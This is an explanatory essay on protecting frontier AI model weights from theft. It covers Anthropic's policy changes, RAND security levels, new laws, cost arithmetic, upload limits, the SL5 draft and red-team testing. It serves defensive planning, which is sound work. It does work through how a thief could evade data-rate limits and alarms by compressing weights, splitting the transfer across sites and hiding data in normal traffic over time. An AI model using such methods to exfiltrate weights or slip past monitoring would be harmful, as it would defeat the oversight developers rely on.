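In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a state, perhaps under pressure.

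In May 2025 the company widened the last exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the change log in Anthropic's current policy. The standard therefore no longer required protection against a sophisticated insider, even one with no link to a state. That month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under the standard.

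Anthropic gave two reasons for the wider exclusion. First, it thought the weapons danger would arise only if many people had an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for getting round the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Second, it thought too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The first reason is plausible, since using such a trick costs much less than the chips needed to run a stolen model. The second is weaker, because a single employee could publish the weights and give many people an unguarded model. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

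Anthropic changed its commitments when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the 2025 version, models that could dramatically accelerate AI research still had to meet a standard designed to stop theft by states. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

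For a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4. For models that automate AI research, it recommends security that prevents even users backed by the most capable states from becoming significantly more able to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. It again suggests roughly SL4, but RAND designed SL4 to protect against routine state operations, so a state that made stealing such a model a top priority might still succeed.

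Anthropic's own plan is more modest. For the weapons model, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse. For research models, it promises to run projects exploring security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep detailed records of its AI development. It would delay a model that automates research if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if all its competitors had strong safeguards and it did not.

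Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Both can be right, because the old promise may have been impossible for one company to keep, but its replacement gives outsiders much less to hold the company to. Anthropic says the earlier policy pushed it to build better filters against misuse, which suggests that firm promises can change what a company does.

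### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others they expect, and put suitable measures in place. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

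The code does not require a particular RAND level. A company that expects a foreign state to attack should include that state in its security goal, but the company makes the first judgement about which attackers to expect. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

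California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, but this requirement covers a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

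New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

GovAI notes that all three laws are based partly on company frameworks. This is practical because legislators can build on methods that companies already use. But a law that makes a company follow its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A company that aims to stop states makes more promises it could break than one that aims to stop only criminals.

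### What a theft costs the company and everyone else

Suppose, for illustration, that a security measure cuts the yearly chance of somebody stealing a developer's weights from 10% to 4%, and that a theft would cost the company $5 billion. This six-point reduction is worth 0.06 × $5 billion, or $300 million a year, to the company, so it should buy the measure at $200 million a year but not at $500 million.

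Suppose a theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, perhaps because criminals use the model to attack hospitals and banks. Preventing that harm is worth another $1.2 billion a year, which brings the total to $1.5 billion. At $500 million, the measure would be well worth it for society, but the company would still lose money by paying for it.

The argument holds even if the estimate is well below $20 billion. At a price of $500 million, the company's own benefit falls $200 million short. Preventing harm to others makes up the difference if that harm exceeds about $3.3 billion per theft ($200 million divided by 0.06).

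Two adjustments would lower the total. First, it should include only the harm the theft adds. If a comparable open-weight model appears eight months later, most of what criminals do after that would probably have happened anyway. Second, some of the company's $5 billion loss may be others' gain. If a rival uses the stolen model to offer a cheaper service, its customers benefit, although other developers may then invest less in research.

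A government can close the gap between private and public benefit by requiring the measure. If the rule covers every leading developer, a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But detailed rules can become outdated, and companies may concentrate on passing inspections. A rule that specifies which attackers developers must be able to stop, and requires independent tests, would give them more freedom to choose their methods.

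Liability would make companies pay for harm to others, which should lead them to spend more on security. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued that obeying a federal safety law should not by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. But victims might struggle to prove that a particular attack used a stolen model, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its worth. California's fines are also small compared with the cost of security. In the example, a developer saves $500 million a year by refusing to buy the measure, while one violation costs it at most $1 million.

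Public funding makes most sense for protections that companies cannot buy or that help many of them at once, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and research on secure chips. Anthropic has called for AI developers to cooperate with government as banks and other critical infrastructure companies do. In the example, a subsidy of just over $200 million a year would persuade the company to buy a measure worth $1.5 billion to everyone, but taxpayers would then cover part of the cost of a risk that the company created and profits from. It would be fairer for developers to pay for protection against criminals and insiders, as other companies do, and for public money to cover only the additional cost of stopping states.

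### Whether to aim at states

Some security specialists doubt that any company could hold off a top-priority state operation for long while its model is in use, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights, engineers have to repair the machines, and answers have to reach customers. They also expect companies to find full isolation too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent.

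Even a good defence may fail eventually. Suppose SL5 gives a developer an 80% chance of keeping its weights secure for two years against a state that keeps trying to steal them. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of a theft is about 11% in the first year and 43% over five years.

Anthropic's experience gives the sceptics some support. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's roadmap, describes a project to test how its work would change under extreme security. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the physical security that would go with them. The change of view is encouraging, but the company is reporting on its own progress, and isolating a prototype is much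 easier than isolating a whole business.

Defences that a state can eventually defeat may still be worth their cost. A developer that can block a state's routine operations forces the state to use one of its few top-priority operations or leave the company alone. Slowing a theft also reduces what the thief gains. If stronger defences extend an operation from six months to eighteen, the model the state wanted may be worse than the best open-weight models by the time the state steals it.

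Delay stops helping if the intruders stay in the network and take the newest model instead. The developer has to find and remove them, for instance by regularly rebuilding important systems from trusted copies. A planner should therefore judge a defence against states by how quickly it detects and removes intruders, as well as by whether it keeps them out.

Another response is to publish the weights, so that no state gains a secret advantage from stealing them. This also lets independent researchers examine the model and smaller companies use it. But publication gives the model to everyone, including criminals, whereas a state that steals the weights has good reason to keep them secret. The risk of theft by a state is a good reason to publish a model only if the public could safely have it anyway. RAND likewise advises developers to base the decision to publish on whether the risks justify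 controlling access.

A developer could also delay training a dangerous model until it can protect the model from theft. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back a model in November to improve its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments could limit the computing power for AI research, or stop companies from training and releasing new models until they have matching safeguards. He preferred the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

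That delay was not about theft, and six weeks would be far too short to build defences against a state. A longer pause would also let foreign competitors catch up unless they agreed to pause too. A long pause would be easier to justify for a model that a state would treat as a top priority than for an ordinary commercial product.

Defences against states require secrecy, which makes outside oversight harder. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap so that attackers learn less about its protections. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. These precautions are sensible, but they leave fewer people able to notice if a company exaggerates its security or understates a danger.

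Independent reviewers can partly make up for what public reports leave out. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. According to CyberScoop, the company has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This access makes the evaluators insiders, so they need the same controls as staff.

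Secrecy can also concentrate power inside the company. If only a few executives know what a model can do and can use it without restrictions, the weights may be safer from foreign spies, but few people can stop them from misusing it. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's industry recommendations therefore call for controls that bind every employee, including the chief executive.

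## Deciding what to pay for first, and testing it

Even a developer that knows which attackers it wants to stop cannot buy every defence at once. RAND advises companies to get one security level working properly before they invest in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. But companies may have to start on defences that take years to build while they are still finishing the lower levels.

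### An order of work

A developer should first pay for measures that help against anyone who tries to break in. It should list its secrets and every copy of its weights, give staff physical security keys, install software fixes promptly, replace exposed passwords and keep access logs for at least two years. These measures matter even to a company that fears only states. They won't keep an intelligence service out, but they force it to risk more expensive tools, such as zero-days, when a stolen password would otherwise have been enough.

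Most of the protections in SL1 and SL2 are available off the shelf. RAND warns that a company at this stage that builds its own security products is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. Covering every system matters more than having sophisticated tools, since an excellent email filter doesn't protect a forgotten server that still accepts a shared password. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what these two levels should contain and disagreed more at each level above, so a planner can be most confident about this part of the budget.

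The developer should next pay for measures that work against both insiders and outsiders who pose as them. An intruder with an engineer's password can do whatever the engineer can do, so limiting the engineer's access also limits the intruder. The developer should first delete spare copies of the weights, because it has to guard and monitor each copy that remains. Revoking access from people who never use it costs almost nothing and can happen in the same week.

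People who do use their access need another way to work before they lose it. If they can run their tests through a narrow interface that doesn't expose the file, the developer can shorten the access list much further. RAND expects such interfaces to remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. The interfaces should contain as little code as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that someone with enough time will find a flaw somewhere in the exposed code.

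Two-person approval, closer monitoring and a limit on outgoing data come next, since they are easier to run when there are few copies and few people to cover. Measures needed only against states, such as isolated networks and shielding, come last. They protect little if the developer buys them too early, because an intelligence service can avoid a shielded room and steal any less secure copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

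A developer that sells access to its model also needs a separate budget from the start for checks on customers' accounts, because none of the measures above hinders a rival that trains on the model's answers.

The table below is a rough judgement of what each measure does on its own once it works properly. "Stops" means it defeats most attempts, and "slows" means the attacker needs more time, money or help.

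| Measure | Criminal group | Insider | Rival using the public interface | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys and prompt updates | Stops | Untouched | Untouched | Slows |
| Few copies of the weights | Slows | Slows | Untouched | Slows |
| Few people with access | Slows | Stops | Untouched | Slows |
| Interface that cannot copy the weights | Slows | Stops | Untouched | Slows |
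| Approval by two people | Slows | Stops if alone | Untouched | Slows |
| Limit on outgoing data (weights only) | Slows | Slows | Untouched | Slows |
| Dividing up algorithmic insights | Slows | Slows | Untouched | Slows |
| Checks on customers' accounts | Slows | Untouched | Slows | Untouched |
| Isolated network | Stops | Slows | Untouched | Slows |
| Shielding and checked supply chains | Slows | Untouched | Untouched | Slows |

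No single measure in the table stops an intelligence service, and spending more on the best one doesn't make up for leaving another out.

### A limit on outgoing data

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a second. The developer can set the limit in hardware or in software, though an intruder might change a software limit.

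The limit on outgoing data still has to let answers reach customers. At about six bytes a word, ten million customers who each receive 1,000 words a day need 60 gigabytes a day, or an average of 0.7 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would cover the average but not a busy hour with twice the usual traffic. A one-megabyte picture uses as much data as about 170,000 words. Customers' questions don't count towards the limit because they are incoming.

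A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out the answers to customers, who would soon complain. Hiding the weights in a small part of the normal traffic would be safer for the thief but much slower. Compression helps the thief, and may shrink the weights by more than the factor of ten that RAND tells planners to allow for. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated that compression could shorten a theft from months to days, although they demonstrated a sixteenfold reduction only on a small model and inferred the largest ratios.

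| Amount the thief has to send | Using the whole limit of 1 megabyte a second | Hiding in 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| One tenth | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| One hundredth | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A thief can also split the file across sites. If five data centres hold the weights and each allows one megabyte a second out, someone inside all five can take a fifth from each and finish in under five days. The developer should therefore set one limit for all its sites together. Splitting the theft over time defeats an alarm that checks only daily totals. A thief who sends out one gigabyte a day adds less than 2% to the 60 gigabytes that customers receive each day, and finishes a copy one tenth the size in 200 days. To catch this, the developer has to keep a running total and compare it with what customers should have received.

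Slowing a theft helps only if somebody notices it before it ends. Suppose the developer has a 3% chance of noticing on any given day. A theft that lasts 23 days then has about a 50% chance of going unnoticed, but one that lasts 2.3 days has a 93% chance. The defence therefore requires paying for people to monitor the limit as well as for the limit itself.

The developer can tighten the upload limit without turning customers away if it sends their answers in fewer bytes. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that the developer keep a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the guarded servers. The strong model writes the answer inside, and the servers send out only the information the weaker model needs to reconstruct it. They send almost nothing for words the weaker model would also have chosen.

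In a small experiment, this method needed less than one bit per token, compared with about 36 bits for plain text at six bytes a word. At that rate, the developer could serve the same customers through a limit 36 times tighter, and the full file would take 2.3 years to steal instead of 23 days. The gain may be smaller in practice. The experiment used small models and fairly simple questions, but customers pay for a leading model to get answers that a weaker one would not predict.

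*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) supports the general approach because text usually compresses better than weights do. It proposes a stricter version for the most capable models, which would answer only a weaker model's questions and use a limited number of bits to do so. The weaker model would then write the full reply to the customer.

A developer can also reduce the share of traffic in which a thief can hide data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate whether the model produced each token it appears to have sent. An answer that differs too much from what the model would have written may contain hidden data.

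The essay by Redwood Research estimated a roughly 25% chance that upload limits could force thieves to enter the building at low cost to the developer, and a roughly 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Its author is not a security specialist and was most uncertain about how much text a leading model would produce in its lifetime, which developers know better than outsiders do. Even a loose limit can be useful. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported that a preliminary version had forced the company to work out how data leaves its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders.

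Limiting how fast data can leave the network doesn't protect a short secret. A ten-page description of a training method has about 5,000 words, or 30 kilobytes, and passes a limit of one megabyte a second in 0.03 seconds. An employee can also remember the method. The limit doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a drive, or from breaking in and using the model on the developer's own machines. It also protects smaller models less, since 100 gigabytes of weights could be copied out in 28 hours.

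### What has to start years early

Some defences against states take longer to build than the warning time a developer is likely to get. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on these defences. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators.

Buildings are the most obvious example. The walls, floor and ceiling of rooms that hold protected systems have to form a continuous barrier. These rooms can't have windows unless safety rules require them, and each entrance needs two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Shielding should be part of the original construction as far as possible, because a developer that leaves it out may have to rebuild a data centre full of expensive chips.

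Chips also take years, because their makers have to design security features in before production starts. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A developer that asks for better security after the design is finished has to wait for a later generation of chips.

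Vetting starts with a long questionnaire modelled on the one for American security clearances. The most sensitive jobs also require interviews with the candidate and referees, and a new check every 13 months. Each protected room must have two authorised people present at all times, which takes more than eight full-time staff per room, or about ten allowing for holidays and illness. A developer can't hire and vet them in the week after a threat appears.

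Suppliers need time because each has to impose the same requirements on its own suppliers. The developer also has to inspect parts for tampering and, where it can, find a second source for important ones.

A planner therefore has to decide before the threat is certain. As an invented example, suppose early work costs $50 million and would make strong protection available two years sooner. If the company needs that protection, it would lose an expected $400 million to theft each year without it. The early work would then save $800 million, so it is worth paying for if the chance of needing the protection is above about 6%. If the protection would prevent only half of the losses, the chance has to be above about 13%. Even a fairly small chance can thus justify an early start.

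The company can start the early work without committing to the whole programme. It can choose a site with room for guards and shielding, write security features into its next chip contract and begin vetting people for the most sensitive jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise a company that may eventually need one of their top two levels of protection for insights to plan its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if full protection is years away.

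### Lost research time and other costs

RAND expects a much greater loss of productivity at SL4 than at lower levels. Up to SL3, a developer mostly has to maintain good security consistently and restrict who can handle the weights. At SL4, it has to shrink the exposed parts of its systems until specialists can check all of them, often by hand. That rules out many convenient tools and slows changes.

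Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold protected weights, because every program would first have to pass testing and receive a digital signature. If that took four hours, a researcher who now tries ten versions of a program in a day could try two. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this slowdown by allowing less thoroughly checked code on confined machines elsewhere in the isolated network, where AI models could run many of their experiments.

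Training across several sites could suffer more. The draft requires each set of machines with direct access to the weights to stay in one building, and any transfer above the data limit to travel on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make some training across distant sites impossible. The rule would cost a developer that has already spread its chips over several regions much more than one that can still choose where to build.

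Few figures on security spending have been published. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025. In August 2026 the company moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would cost $75 million a year, although only some of their work is security. The company may give up more than that in the products and research they would otherwise have worked on.

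Stopping an intrusion can be expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that a developer loses computing time when it shuts machines down to contain an attack. At the assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $29 million over three days. An executive who first sees that figure during an attack may hesitate, so the company should decide beforehand who can order a shutdown and on what evidence.

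### Current work on SL5 and government help

The SL5 Task Force wants leading developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of putting SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart (2025), in a talk in *Security*, described a group of about 40 members that wanted to create this option within three years. By March 2026 the group had about 100 people on technical work alone, but its target date was no earlier.

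That may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The draft also doesn't explain how to offer a protected model to ordinary customers, because it covers only training and internal use on a network with no public connection. Data still has to enter that network, and nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

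Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds to an existing American catalogue of security controls, so it should be easier to adopt for companies that already use the catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach until there is a data centre standard written for AI. It also warns that monitoring tools that work in an ordinary office network may not keep up with the traffic in an AI data centre.

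Government help matters most where a private company can't legally get what it needs. An employer can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts, for example. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law as possible ways round this. Some equipment is also available only to governments and their contractors, including the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for its most demanding uses. A developer without a government contract has to use the best commercial version.

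Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach that level. American agencies are already working on standards. The programme for a workshop held by the standards agency NIST (2026) listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centre security from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. The SL3 standard may help more companies than the SL5 draft, because most developers could act on it without waiting for new chips or government clearances.

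### Testing the plan

A developer can hire an outside team to attack it, which security specialists call red-teaming. The contract should name the kind of attacker the team will imitate. If it only says "try to break in" and the team fails, the developer won't know whether its defences are good or the team ran out of time. The developer can base the terms on RAND's scale instead. To imitate a crime syndicate, it could hire ten experienced professionals for three months. At an assumed $25,000 a month each, they would cost $750,000, which is within the budget RAND gives such a group.

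To imitate an intelligence service, a test team can start with something the service would probably obtain, such as control of an engineer's laptop. From SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, as well as tests of physical security. From SL4, the testers should have experience with intelligence agencies, and the developer should regularly try to get the weights out by automated and manual means. It can use a file of random numbers as large as the weights, so that a successful test doesn't create another copy of the real weights.

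A few failed test attacks are weak evidence that a defense works. If a certain kind of attack works 40% of the time, three independent attempts still have about a 22% chance of all failing. If it works 10% of the time, the developer would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The testing team's account of how far it got and which alarm stopped it is therefore more useful than the final result.

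Insider exercises start from a normal employee's access. The developer can ask a trusted engineer to remove the dummy file without telling the monitoring team, or send a colleague a plausible request for approval that the colleague should refuse. It can also have an absent employee ask a colleague to scan the employee's badge at the office, as Linwei Ding did. Staff should know that these exercises take place and that nobody will punish them for being fooled, or they may hide real mistakes.

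These exercises also let the developer measure how long it takes to detect and stop a theft. That time has to be shorter than the quickest theft the plan is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, a compressed copy could leave in 2.3 days, or about 56 hours. If the developer stops four test thefts after 2, 6, 10 and 90 hours, the average is 27 hours, well under that limit, but the slowest response is about a day and a half too late. Planners should find out whether the alarm failed in the slow cases or somebody ignored it.

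An independent audit checks whether the documented controls exist in practice. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 up. The auditor should report to the board, not to the head of security, whose work is under review. Choosing names from the access list and asking who approved each one is a better test than reading the policy on approvals. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 about a 95% chance.

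### Signs that the plan is failing

Forgotten copies of the weights are the clearest warning that a developer's security has gaps. Engineers make copies for tests, backups and moves between data centres, and may not delete them afterwards. The developer should search its storage for very large files and compare the results with its official list of copies. If the search finds a copy that isn't on the list, the developer has to delete it and also find out who could open it and how many other copies the same process made.

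Access lists tend to grow because a manager who adds someone solves a problem that day, while nobody gains much from removing a name. A list of 50 people that grows by 5% a month has about 90 after a year. The developer can make access expire automatically and report the number of people on the list to staff each month. That number can be misleading even when it falls, if people have started sharing accounts or using an AI agent that has wider access than they do.

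Exceptions for senior staff are especially dangerous because executives may have wider access than engineers and be easier for an attacker to identify. Yet an executive who finds security keys or a locked-down laptop inconvenient can often get a waiver that an engineer could not. Each exception should have an end date and a record of who accepted the risk. If the same exception comes up for renewal several times, the company should either change the rule for everybody or enforce it.

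Testing can reveal other warning signs. If a red team gets in through the same weakness two years running, the company has a problem with its management as well as its software. If staff routinely close alarms within seconds, there may be too many to investigate. A company that postpones every test until after the next product launch probably expects bad results.

A threat model can become outdated even if every control in it still works. A developer that planned for criminals when its best model wrote marketing copy may not reconsider who would want to steal a later model that finds zero-days. A yearly review is too slow if new models arrive every few months. The developer should also revise the threat model before it trains a much more capable model, opens an office or data centre in another country, gives a supplier access to the weights, or takes on military work. Each revision should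 name the attackers the company has decided not to defend against and the executive who approved this.
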